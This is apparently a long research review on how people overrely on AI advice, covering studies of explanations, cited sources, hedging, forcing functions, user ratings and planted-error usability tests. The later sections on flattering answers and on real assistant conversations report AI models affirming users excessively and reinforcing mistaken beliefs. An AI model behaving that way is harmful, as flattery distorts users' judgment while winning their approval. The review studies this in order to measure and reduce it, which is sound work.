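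Doctors may react similarly. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied dermatology advice with citations and concluded that a citation meant to enable scrutiny "can instead substitute for it". This held even when the advice was wrong, so no source could really have supported it. The analysis of when doctors resisted advice covered only 48 decisions, and the researchers rated how supportive the citations looked instead of varying them experimentally. The study suggests that professional training may not protect people from being swayed by a plausible citation, but it can't show how strong the effect is.

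The evidence is mixed on whether linking claims more closely to their supporting evidence helps. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that connects each claim in an answer about research papers to the evidence for it. The 26 participants trusted the language model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but did not rely on it significantly less. A study this small could have missed a moderate effect on reliance, but it gives a reason not to assume that people who become more sceptical will also act differently.

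People can also catch an error when an answer contradicts itself. One question in Kim and colleagues' experiment was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The wrong response was "yes", but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million out of about 430 million, roughly half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions like this. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with these explanations, against 83.3% of those with consistent explanations.

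Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight such contradictions. The manager might have noticed her wrong figure if the summary had also reported that costs rose from £100 million to £114 million, and highlighting the two statements would have made this more likely. But the software would miss wrong explanations that are consistent. None of the explanations for right answers contained contradictions, so we can't tell from the experiment how often a highlight would lead people to reject a right answer.

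### Better judgment, or just more or less acceptance

The two experiments by Kim and colleagues allow a rough comparison of how sources, explanations and expressions of doubt affected acceptance of answers. The figures for sources and explanations are differences from the answer alone, while those for doubt are differences between hedged and unhedged answers in the same group.

| Addition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
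|---|---|---|
| Explanation | +11.0 points | +4.6 points |
| Sources | +6.2 points | −10.0 points |
| Explanation and sources | +12.7 points | −1.3 points |
| First-person doubt | −3.0 points | −8.4 points |
| Impersonal doubt | −11.7 points | −15.2 points |

The evidence is strongest that sources help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones when sources were provided. This depends on the sources being accurate and on at least some people opening them. Visible contradictions probably help too, though none of these experiments tested how they affect acceptance of right answers.

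Explanations mainly make people more likely to accept an AI's answer. In the table, they raised acceptance more for right answers than for wrong ones, but Kim and colleagues report a significant difference between the two only for sources. Explanations protect people from overreliance when they make the answer easier to check, which G11, the guideline on explanations, doesn't require.

The main effect of an AI expressing uncertainty is that people accept its answers less often. A general disclaimer does the same, if it has any effect. Expressed uncertainty can improve people's judgment if it appears more often on wrong answers or prompts people to check. The same is true of confidence scores. A product can satisfy G2 with hedges that are unrelated to which answers are wrong.

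## Whether friction and forcing functions reduce overreliance

Explanations, hedges and sources are easy to ignore. When Kim and colleagues gave people clickable sources, most never opened one. Friction makes these aids harder to ignore because it adds a step before people see an answer or can use it.

The cognitive forcing function, the best-known kind of friction, comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, diagnostic time-outs and requirements to rule out an alternative diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment that later work on friction regularly cites.

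### What each design should change

If people decide before they see the AI's answer, they can't anchor on it, that is, start from it and adjust too little. They can also compare it with their own answer, and a disagreement may make them curious about the AI's reasons. The manager with the forty-page report had no view about cost growth, so she could only have guessed, but a guess of 10% might still have made the assistant's 4% look odd.

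A delay before the AI's answer should give people time to form their own hypothesis, which they then check against the AI's explanation. This works only if they spend the delay thinking about the question, and the manager would probably have spent a thirty-second delay on her email.

Some designs hide the AI's answer until the person requests it. People sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for, and Buçinca and colleagues expected people who asked for a suggestion to pay more attention to its explanation. This design would have changed nothing for the manager, who had already asked for her summary.

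A system can also give part of the answer, or the reasons without the conclusion, and leave the person to finish. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that withholding the recommendation makes people consider several options and their trade-offs, but objects that these designs still supply information only about the option the machine chose. The assistant could have left the cost figure blank and linked to the table. The manager would then have filled in 14%, but she would have had to do a little of the work she had delegated.

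Finally, the system can ask users why its answer might be wrong. The question should get them to look for errors in the output rather than judge how well it reads. A vague question such as "Are you sure?" makes it easy to say yes without checking. If the assistant had asked whether 4% was the figure before or after inflation, the manager would have had to open the report to reply.

### An experiment with meals

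Buçinca and colleagues showed participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. Participants chose each ingredient from about ten options, so guessing would get one choice right about 10% of the time and both right about 1% of the time.

A simulated AI picked the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing another one. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photo could see that an ingredient was missing.

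There were six conditions:

- no AI
- the AI's suggestion with an explanation
- the same, with the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure
- a button that people had to click to see the suggestion and explanation
- a first decision without help, followed by the suggestion and a chance to change the decision
- a 30-second wait before the suggestion appeared

None of these asked people why the AI might be wrong, although a later paper on AI-assisted writing describes the experiment that way.

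The researchers recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They kept 199 for the analysis, mainly by excluding those who often chose to remove an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. Each person answered twelve scored questions with each of two designs, and the AI was wrong on three of each twelve. The table combines the two conditions with immediate explanations into one group and the three with forcing functions into another.

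| | No AI | Explanations | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: accepted its ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: accepted its full suggestion | – | 30% | 26% |
| AI wrong: made the best full decision | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All questions: chose the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: made the best full decision | 17% | 35% | 33% |

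Forcing functions significantly reduced overreliance in the choice of ingredient, from 64% to 48%. Overreliance in the full decision fell from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant change, though people with forcing functions made the best decision more often when the AI was wrong than people without them. The three forcing functions didn't differ significantly. An average of about 47 people used each design, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the designs.

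When the AI was wrong, people with forcing functions still did much worse than people who had no AI. Bad advice cut the share who found the right ingredient from 49% to 8%, and forcing functions raised it only to 27%.

Over all questions, forcing functions made no significant difference to accuracy. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions. By a rough estimate from the averages in the table, people chose the right ingredient on about 72% of these questions with explanations and 67% with forcing functions. This 5-point loss nearly cancels the 19-point gain on questions where the AI was wrong, because there were three times as many questions where it was right. As in the earlier example with 100 cases, friction made people better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

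### Ratings and need for cognition

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings support this only in part. On a five-point scale, people rated forcing functions as more complex than explanations (2.95 against 2.64), a statistically significant difference. Trust (3.72 against 3.91) and willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) were slightly but not significantly lower for forcing functions. People found the task equally difficult with both types of design.

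The other support for the trade-off is that people who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its suggestion was wrong. These correlations don't establish that forcing functions made people dislike a system, because someone who overlooks a system's errors has little reason to think badly of it.

The researchers worried that friction might mostly help people who already enjoy effortful thinking, so they also divided participants at the median by need for cognition, a measure of that enjoyment. The first three rows below show what people did about the ingredient when the AI was wrong.

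| | High need, explanations | High need, forcing | Low need, explanations | Low need, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Chose another wrong ingredient | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Would use it often (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

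People with a high need for cognition overrelied significantly less and made significantly better full decisions when the AI was wrong. Neither change was significant among the others, although they found the right ingredient more often. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing functions helped the first group more and could widen the gap between the two. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they tested each half of the participants separately. A significant fall of 20 points in one half and a non-significant fall of 13 in the other don't show that the falls differ.

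Ibrahim and colleagues cite this experiment for the claim that people with a low need for cognition are more likely to overrely. But when shown explanations, these people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong ingredients than the other participants did (50% versus 77%). This was largely because they made more errors of their own, so the lower rate isn't evidence of better judgment.

The trade-off with ratings was clearest among the half of participants who enjoy thinking more. They trusted and liked forcing functions significantly less, while the other half's ratings hardly changed. If a company removed friction because users who enjoy thinking complained, it might therefore be removing it for the ones it had helped most.

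### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on work closer to the manager's than choosing an ingredient, which is a small decision with one right answer. Each of 214 participants reviewed five pieces of AI writing, such as a summary of a news article, together with the plan the AI had followed for each. Three of the plans contained an error that carried over into the writing. For example, the plan for tidying up the minutes of a council meeting was missing a necessary step.

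Everyone first rated how ready the work was. One group then had to pick a step of the plan and identify the AI's assumptions behind it. Another had to name the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. Feedback that accepted a flawed plan or draft counted as overreliance, so the study measured behaviour as well as opinions.

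Overreliance was lowest in the group that looked for assumptions and highest in the group that imagined a failure, and only these two groups differed significantly. According to the abstract, the exercise on assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but neither exercise led to significantly different overreliance from clicking "Proceed". The experiment is therefore better evidence that the choice of question affects overreliance than that asking a question reduces it.

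A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between tasks and people, appears to contradict the main result. The paper reports that looking for assumptions more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with clicking "Proceed". It also reports that people did better on the flawed drafts than on the sound ones, although they did worse on them in the raw figures. Both discrepancies would disappear if the model had actually predicted inaccurate feedback. The adjusted analysis would then favour looking for assumptions even over "Proceed", but as published it can't support either conclusion.

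People rated the combination of both exercises as significantly more helpful than either one alone, but it didn't significantly reduce overreliance. They found looking for assumptions the least demanding, but average workload over the whole task was about the same in every group, so a forcing function needn't feel like much extra work.

Interviews with twelve other people give some idea of how the exercises worked. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. The exercise on assumptions led this participant back to a step of the plan where the AI had relied on information that wasn't in the source. Participants often reopened the source while answering, even if they had paid little attention to it before. Another participant complained that imagining a failure "interrupted my thought process".

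### Partial answers and slower chatbots

Withholding part of an answer has had mixed success. In an experiment by de Jong and others (2025), as reported by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people relied less on incorrect AI answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, and even less when they saw a complete solution. This is a problem for the theory behind forcing functions, because the complete solution reduced overreliance more while demanding less of people. The result is consistent with the view that people catch errors when checking is easy, since a complete solution gives them every step to check.

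Chen and Gero tried a wider range of designs in their study of chatbots. Some restricted what participants could do with a response. In one, participants had to hold down the keys 1, 2, 9 and 0 together to keep the text visible, and in another the text disappeared after 15 seconds. Other designs required participants to contribute something, such as a prompt of at least 20 words or a draft of their own answer before the chatbot replied. Of the remaining two, one cut the chatbot's responses to a single sentence and the other replaced them with questions.

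All six designs increased perceived workload, time on task and people's feeling that the text was their own, but their effects on memory for the text varied. The study didn't measure whether people accepted errors, so it can't show whether such friction reduces overreliance.

Chen and Gero's findings help explain why friction sometimes fails. They found that friction was useful when people spent the extra effort forming, interpreting or assembling their text, and obstructive when they spent it satisfying the interface. Holding four keys, for example, takes effort unrelated to whether a figure is right. The team had already discarded some ideas for similar reasons, including long waits, which seemed punitive in a quick exchange, and shaking text.

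### Fewer requests for help

In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of requiring an extra click to see a language model's answer. They asked 100 people multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology. Participants could press a button to see the model's answer, but those in the friction group sometimes had to press a second one. The second button appeared only in subjects where the participant had beaten the model in a short quiz, along with a message comparing the model's expected score with theirs.

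This selective friction is meant to discourage people from consulting the AI only where they know more than it does. The researchers lowered the model's accuracy in two subjects, so it was right about 30% of the time in foreign policy and mathematics, 60% in computer science and 90% in biology.

People in the friction group looked at the model's answers significantly less often, and their accuracy didn't change significantly. Collins and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in overreliance. But they measured how often people looked at an answer, not whether people accepted it when it was wrong. Some participants looked out of curiosity or to confirm an answer they already had. If those participants would have ignored a wrong answer anyway, looking less often didn't reduce their overreliance.

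The most instructive result was in biology, where the friction group also consulted the model less, even though no one outscored the model and so no one saw the second button. Participants in both groups averaged 67% there, so they could have gained a lot from a model that was right about 90% of the time. Collins and colleagues call this a spillover. They suggest that reading about the model's weakness in mathematics may have lowered people's opinion of it in every subject or made them more confident in themselves.

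The message also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the click, because the message might have worked just as well without a second button. One participant gave "being told the AI would mostly get it wrong" as a reason not to look.

Selective friction depends on knowing whether the user or the model is better at a subject, and five quiz questions per subject are weak evidence of that. In mathematics, where the model's accuracy was 30%, someone who guessed among four options on every question would have had a 37% chance of getting at least two of five right and reading that they were better than the model.

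### Less overreliance without better reliance

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked whether people who accept bad advice less often also become better at telling it from good advice. They had 400 people answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was right about half the time.

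One group saw the advice unchanged. The others saw it with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the conclusion removed. Without its conclusion, the advice argued for an option without naming it, or gave the steps of a calculation without the result. Removing the conclusion is the closest of the three changes to a forcing function.

Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. They divided the rate at which people followed helpful advice by the rate at which people followed unhelpful advice. A ratio of 1 means people followed both equally often, and a higher ratio means they were better at telling helpful advice from unhelpful advice.

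On the logic questions, removing the conclusion and highlighting uncertain words each made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice. People also seemed to follow right advice less often, but not significantly so, and the ratio didn't improve significantly. For the jars, removing the conclusion again helped people resist bad advice, but it also took them significantly longer. When the researchers counted any movement towards the advice as reliance, removing the conclusion also made people ignore more of the good advice. No addition significantly improved final performance in either task.

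Only the disclaimer clearly improved the ratio, and only on the logic questions. This is surprising because the same sentence appeared under both right and wrong advice. It may have prompted participants to reread the question, which would help them whether the advice was right or wrong. The study had just two logic questions, so the result needs repeating before a product team relies on it. Bo and colleagues also suspect that a fixed disclaimer loses its effect as people get used to it.

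Everyone decided on an answer before seeing the AI's advice, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of deciding first. But that step wasn't enough to make people follow the AI only when it was right. They got 36.0% of the logic questions right alone and 46.1% after the advice, but would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it. In some conditions, their confidence rose more after they followed bad advice or rejected good advice than after they chose well.

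### Forcing functions with no clear effect

Some experiments have found no clear benefit. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe one with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The interventions failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition, much as one would expect from the experiment with meals.

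The task may explain why friction failed. A person who thinks harder about a photograph of a meal can notice bread that the AI missed. But a patient's or defendant's file may contain nothing that proves a prediction wrong, even if friction makes people study it longer and more carefully.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found no clear benefit from requiring people to write a response to warnings about manipulative chatbots. These people followed 63.0% of the steered recommendations, which didn't differ significantly from the rate with no warning or with a plain one. The team suggests that repeated demands in a long conversation may compete for people's attention.

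### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured.

| Experiment | Behaviour | Perceptions | Effect of friction on overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Choice of ingredient and replacement | Trust, preference, difficulty, complexity | Lower for the ingredient, unclear for the full decision |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Whether feedback accepted flawed work | Workload, helpfulness | Differed between two exercises, but neither clearly beat "Proceed" |
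| Chen and Gero | Time, memory for the text | Workload, ownership | Not measured |
| Collins and colleagues | Requests for the AI's answer, accuracy | Beliefs about one's own and the AI's ability | Not measured directly |
| Bo and colleagues | Answers before and after advice, time | Confidence, helpfulness | Lower, but usually without better discrimination |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Compliance with steered advice | Awareness of manipulation | No clear change in compliance from forcing |

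The comparison groups differ too. In the experiment with meals, people without a forcing function saw the AI's suggestion at once. In the experiments by Bo and colleagues and by Ghosh and colleagues, even the comparison groups had to commit to an answer or a rating before the point where the friction was tested. Ghosh and colleagues also offered a bonus for good feedback. Participants in both studies may already have been thinking fairly hard, so further friction would add less.

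Friction can prompt people to use knowledge they already have, but it can't supply knowledge they lack. Of the people who had no AI, 49% found the right ingredient in the meals that the AI got wrong, so many participants could do better than the AI if they looked for themselves. But a 30-second pause won't help someone who can't tell which inflation adjustment the budget needs.

Friction should therefore work better for experts, though they need it less where their quick judgments are good. Buçinca and colleagues expect their results to hold for experts, who also take mental shortcuts, but they tested members of the public on a task with no serious consequences.

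The AI's accuracy matters at least as much. Suppose people behaved as they did in the experiment with meals, but with a better or worse AI. The share of questions on which they found the right ingredient would then be roughly as follows:

| AI is right in | With explanations | With forcing functions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 40% | 47% |
| 75% of cases | 56% | 57% |
| 90% of cases | 66% | 63% |

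Based on these figures, forcing functions improve accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. The exact threshold is uncertain because it depends on small differences between averages, and people might behave differently with another AI. But the earlier formula for final accuracy implies that friction for a more accurate AI has to be more selective or guard against more serious errors.

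### What a guideline could recommend

The evidence supports adding friction where three conditions hold, but not as a general rule: accepting a wrong output would do much more harm than rejecting a correct one, users can recognise the error, and errors are reasonably common. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using the strongest forcing functions only in the small share of cases where a model predicts that they will substantially improve the decision. The spillover into biology suggests that even well-targeted friction can lower people's reliance elsewhere.

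A guideline should also specify what the friction has to make people do. Users can get through waits, extra clicks and awkward keys without looking at the evidence, even though these are easy for a product team to add and for an evaluator to check. A step that takes the user to a source, a premise or a missing figure is more likely to expose an error, but none of these experiments compared the two kinds of step directly.

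A responsible guideline might read: "Before users act on an output that could do serious harm if wrong, ask them to complete one specific check that could reveal the error. Test the check with users, and count the wrong outputs they accept, the right outputs they reject and the time they spend." Taking all three measurements matters as much as the check itself, because a team that counts only the wrong outputs users accept would approve friction that makes them reject everything.

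For the manager, such a guideline would rule out a confirmation box on each of the summary's thirty statements. When she prepares to send the summary to the colleague who sets the budget, the assistant could instead leave the cost figure blank, open the report at the right table, and ask her to enter the number. That would take her about thirty seconds, and she couldn't easily do it without seeing the 14%.

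## Whether satisfaction and trust scores reveal overreliance

Satisfaction and trust ratings are the easiest way for a team to test a check added to the manager's assistant, but they can reflect only the errors people notice. They are a poor measure of overreliance, which consists largely of unnoticed errors. The manager would have given the original assistant high marks for both satisfaction and trust, because she never learned that the 4% was wrong.

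### How people rated products that follow the guidelines

The main user test of Microsoft's 18 guidelines relied on ratings and stated preferences. Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, ran a separate factorial survey for each guideline, in which people read short scenarios that differed in a few chosen respects and answered questions about them.

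Each participant read about two fictional products, Kelso and Ione, identical except that one applied the guideline and the other violated it. In the survey on G1, for example, one presentation coach listed what it would comment on, such as speaking speed and filler words, while the other promised only to improve the user's style. Some participants read that both products sometimes made mistakes but worked well "most of the time", while others read that both products only "sometimes" worked well. All the products were office tools, such as slide editors, spreadsheets and email.

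Participants rated each product on 13 seven-point scales:

- feelings: in control, productive, secure, uncertain, inadequate
- trust: trust, reliability, suspicion, expectation of harm
- perceived quality: usefulness, performance, intention to use the product, willingness to recommend it

They then saw the two scenarios side by side, chose the product they would rather use and explained why.

Li and colleagues collected 1,300 responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They discarded the surveys on G2 and G16 because the scenarios failed to convey the intended difference. After attention checks, the remaining 16 surveys had 1,043 participants, of whom 904 (87%) preferred the product that applied the guideline. The table gives some of the results, where an effect is the share of the variation in ratings that the guideline accounts for. Li and colleagues count 0.02 as small, 0.13 as medium and 0.26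 as large.

| Guideline | What the product that applied it did | Preferred it | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| G4 Relevant information | Defined acronyms as the user's workplace uses them | 61% | Negligible |
| G9 Efficient correction | Let users edit a suggested slide layout | 93% | 0.20 |
| G10 Scope services when in doubt | Offered a list of words when unsure which one the user was typing | 94% | 0.09 |
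| G11 Explanations | Made an explanation of its suggested charts available | 98% | 0.14 |
| G12 Recent interactions | Listed recent files when the user attached one | 87% | Negligible |
| G17 Global controls | Let users mark contacts as important | 89% | 0.05 |

Li and colleagues warn against ranking the guidelines by these figures, because each survey used a different scenario.

The result for G11 matters most for overreliance. The scenario mentioned an explanation but never showed it, so participants couldn't tell whether it was any good. They still rated the product as more trustworthy and more reliable, and the gain in trust was slightly larger when the AI worked less well. A team that measured only trust would count this as a success, but Li and colleagues call the finding concerning and warn that people might over-trust a system merely because an explanation exists.

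The test of G2, the guideline on making clear how well the system works, produced no usable result. One product's slide designs were described as ones the user "might like" and the other's as ones the user "will like". Of the 60 people who passed the attention check, 22 couldn't tell the products apart, and another 20 noticed the wording but didn't take it as a sign of how well the product worked. A practitioner in Amershi and colleagues' study had accepted a very similar phrase as a clear application of G2, so an evaluator can judge that a design meets the guideline even if most users learn nothing about errors from it.

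Some of the participants' comments suggest that a design people like less can make them more careful. One person, who preferred an email application without the control for marking contacts, expected it to fail and so "would be watching it more closely". In the survey on G5, about social norms, a writing tool either suggested a change politely or announced "You made a mistake". One person preferred the blunt version because its confidence "makes me trust it more than I trust myself". These are single comments about imagined products, but they concern checking and deferring, which none of the 13 scales measured.

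The results for G10 show that users can also like features that protect them. People liked being offered a list of words instead of having the product guess, and 31 of the 66 participants said the list would reduce errors.

Surveys were a sensible way for Li and colleagues to study how each guideline affects people's perceptions. They can't provide evidence on overreliance, because participants only read about products and received no AI advice that they could wrongly accept or reject. The scenarios also told everyone that the product made mistakes, which the manager would have had to discover for herself. The reported quality of the AI seldom changed the effect of a guideline, and Li and colleagues suspect that reading one sentence about mistakes can't replace the frustration of experiencing them.

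An average rating can also hide differences between users. In *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans*, Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) reanalysed data from 1,016 participants in these 16 surveys. They grouped people by five cognitive styles: attitude to risk, confidence with computers, motivation for using technology, information processing style and learning style. They found 112 patterns that the pooled data had hidden. A product's average trust score could stay level while trust rose among people who tolerate risk and fell among cautious ones. The reanalysis can't show which group would accept more errors, because it uses the same ratings.

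### Two invented products

Suppose two assistants use the same model to summarise the same reports. One shows a plain summary with a short note on how the assistant prepared it. The other links each figure to its source and prompts users to open some of the links before they send the summary. Participants in a usability test judge 100 figures with each assistant, and ten of the figures are wrong. The numbers in this example are invented.

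| | Plain summary | Linked summary |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Time taken | 20 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Right figures accepted (of 90) | 88 | 86 |
| Wrong figures accepted (of 10) | 8 | 3 |
| Overreliance | 80% | 30% |
| Underreliance | 2% | 4% |
| Figures judged correctly | 90% | 93% |

The plain summary scores better on satisfaction, trust and speed, although its users accept more than twice as many errors as users of the linked summary. This is partly because checking takes time, and people in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment also found forcing functions more complex. But each summary contains ten mistakes, and users notice only two in the plain one and seven in the linked one, which makes the linked product seem to run on a worse AI. The lower trust of its users is closer to what the model's accuracy warrants.

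Microsoft's overreliance framework already lists task accuracy alongside time and satisfaction, but accuracy here is only three points higher with the linked summary. Many teams would keep the plain version unless they also saw that users accepted eight wrong figures with it and three with the linked one.

High scores aren't evidence of overreliance either. If the model made no mistakes, the plain summary would be the better product and its ratings would be justified. A team can't tell from the scores alone whether the model is reliable or users are missing its mistakes.

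### Flattering answers

Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them too much, show the same gap in real ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did.

They then ran two preregistered experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and read an AI response that sided with either the writer or the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

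| Effect of the flattering AI, compared with the critical one | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's performance | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

A team comparing these two models on quality, trust and intended reuse would have chosen the flattering one on all three. Participants couldn't easily have corrected for the flattery, because they described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one.

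The experiment with imagined disputes comes closer to measuring overreliance, because the forum's verdict can stand in for a right answer. Nobody knows who was right in the participants' own conflicts, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous ones. The critical chatbot was also told to find the person's behaviour morally unacceptable, so people may have rated it lower for being unfair as well as for disagreeing. A balanced chatbot might have received higher ratings.

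The evidence is indirect for interface design because Cheng and colleagues mainly changed what the model said, not how a product displayed it. They did test style in the imagined disputes, where half of the responses sounded like a close friend and half like a machine. The friendly style didn't affect people's judgments of the dispute, but it affected their moral trust in the AI and, depending on whether the AI flattered them, their wish to use it again. A product's style can therefore change its ratings without changing users' judgments.

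### Approval in real conversations

Data from a real product support the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by the AI company Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments or lead the user to act against their own values. A language model classified the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings fell within one severity level of a human's.

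Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might distort the user's picture of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations. The risk usually came from the AI agreeing with what the user already believed, and less often from it inventing false information.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This held for all three kinds of risk. The pattern is a correlation, and some of it may arise because people rate conversations about their relationships more warmly than conversations about code. The risk was about 8% in relationship conversations but below 1% in software development. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings may partly reflect a genuine wish to defer to the AI.

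They also searched for signs of actual harm, such as users who regretted sending a message the AI had drafted. They treat their counts as a lower limit, because someone who regrets a decision may never return to the conversation to say so. A product team's own feedback has the same problem. If her colleague found the mistake weeks after she forwarded the summary, the manager wouldn't go back to press thumbs-down.

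The study offers little evidence about office work, where users can check the figures in a summary and seldom seek approval. Its lesson for designers concerns the thumbs-up button, a common way to apply G15, the guideline on encouraging feedback. Developers often use such ratings to train models as well as to evaluate them, so if people reward agreeable answers, the feedback could make the next model more agreeable. In Li and colleagues' survey on G15, 21 of the 66 participants assumed that a product that asked for feedback would adapt to their needs. It might, but what people approve of can differ from what they need.

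### Acceptance rate as a product measure

Teams can also log how often users accept the text or code a product suggests, but a high acceptance rate does not prove that the suggestions are good.

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked users of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, how it affected their productivity, and compared the answers with usage data (*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, 2022). The share of suggestions that users accepted was a better predictor of how productive they felt than measures of whether the accepted code was still in place later.

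A team that wants satisfied users has good reason to track acceptance, but acceptance doesn't measure code quality, because the researchers validated it against perceived productivity. A programmer may feel productive while accepting code with an unnoticed flaw. Persistence has a similar weakness, since unnoticed flaws persist too. A programmer may also accept a suggestion in order to run and check it, so acceptance can reflect either careful use or overreliance.

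An acceptance rate higher than the AI's accuracy does reveal some overreliance. Suppose the AI gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and people accept 91. Even if they accept all 80 right answers, they must also accept 11 of the 20 wrong ones, so overreliance is at least 55%. If they accepted 80 or fewer, every accepted answer could be right, so the acceptance rate alone would not establish any overreliance.

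To estimate overreliance at any acceptance rate, a team can check a random sample of the outputs people accepted and another of those they rejected. In the earlier example with the plain interface, the team would estimate that about 15 of every 91 accepted outputs and 5 of every 9 rejected ones were wrong, so people accepted about 15 of every 20 wrong outputs, or 75%. The team needs both samples because the share of accepted outputs that are wrong (16%) looks fairly harmless on its own.

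Rewarding a team for raising acceptance makes the problem worse. The team can raise it by improving the suggestions, but also by making them sound more certain or hiding the source links, and all three changes would look like progress in the logs.

### What a usability test should add

Researchers who study reliance have mostly stopped using trust as a proxy for it, but they haven't agreed on what to measure instead. The review by Raees and Papangelis included only experiments with at least one behavioural measure of appropriate reliance, but of the 22 it covered, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which can't show whether people relied on the right answers. Twenty also collected subjective ratings, and Raees and Papangelis conclude that these don't necessarily reveal whether reliance is appropriate. People can express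 great trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

Two newer measures separate good judgment from lucky agreement. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Both are more informative than a single agreement rate, but they require participants to answer before they see the AI's advice. That step is itself a forcing function, so a team that used these measures on the manager's assistant would be testing a different product from the one she uses.

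For ordinary products, a planted-error test is more practical. The team prepares outputs with known answers, puts mistakes into some of them, and records what people do with each. A test of the office assistant could run as follows:

1. Collect real mistakes the assistant has made, and plant similar ones in a set of summaries. Include omissions as well as wrong figures.
2. Ask participants to prepare the summaries for a colleague, without telling them to look for errors.
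3. For each planted error, record whether it survives in what they send. For a matching set of correct statements, record whether participants remove or change them.
4. Report overreliance and underreliance separately, next to time and satisfaction.
5. Tell participants about the errors, then ask for their ratings again.

The repeated ratings would show how much of the product's popularity depended on mistakes participants hadn't noticed. Explaining the errors afterwards is also the honest thing to do, and Cheng and colleagues gave a similar explanation to everyone who had talked to their chatbots. Planting errors in people's real work would be much riskier, because someone could pass on a wrong figure before anyone explained it.

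Such a test needs more people than a heuristic evaluation. If ten participants each meet five planted errors, the team has 50 chances to see whether someone accepts an error. An overreliance rate of 60% would then have a margin of error of about 14 points, and somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to be similar. This is precise enough to distinguish the two invented products, at 80% and 30%, but not two designs that differ by ten points. The experiments in the review had about 309 participants on average.

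The number of planted errors also affects the result. Participants who find several mistakes in the first summary will probably read the next one with more suspicion than they would at work. If the assistant normally gets one figure in 300 wrong, a test with one wrong figure in ten will probably make users look more careful than they are. Planting fewer errors makes the test more realistic, but each participant provides less data, so the team has to recruit more people or accept a less certain estimate.

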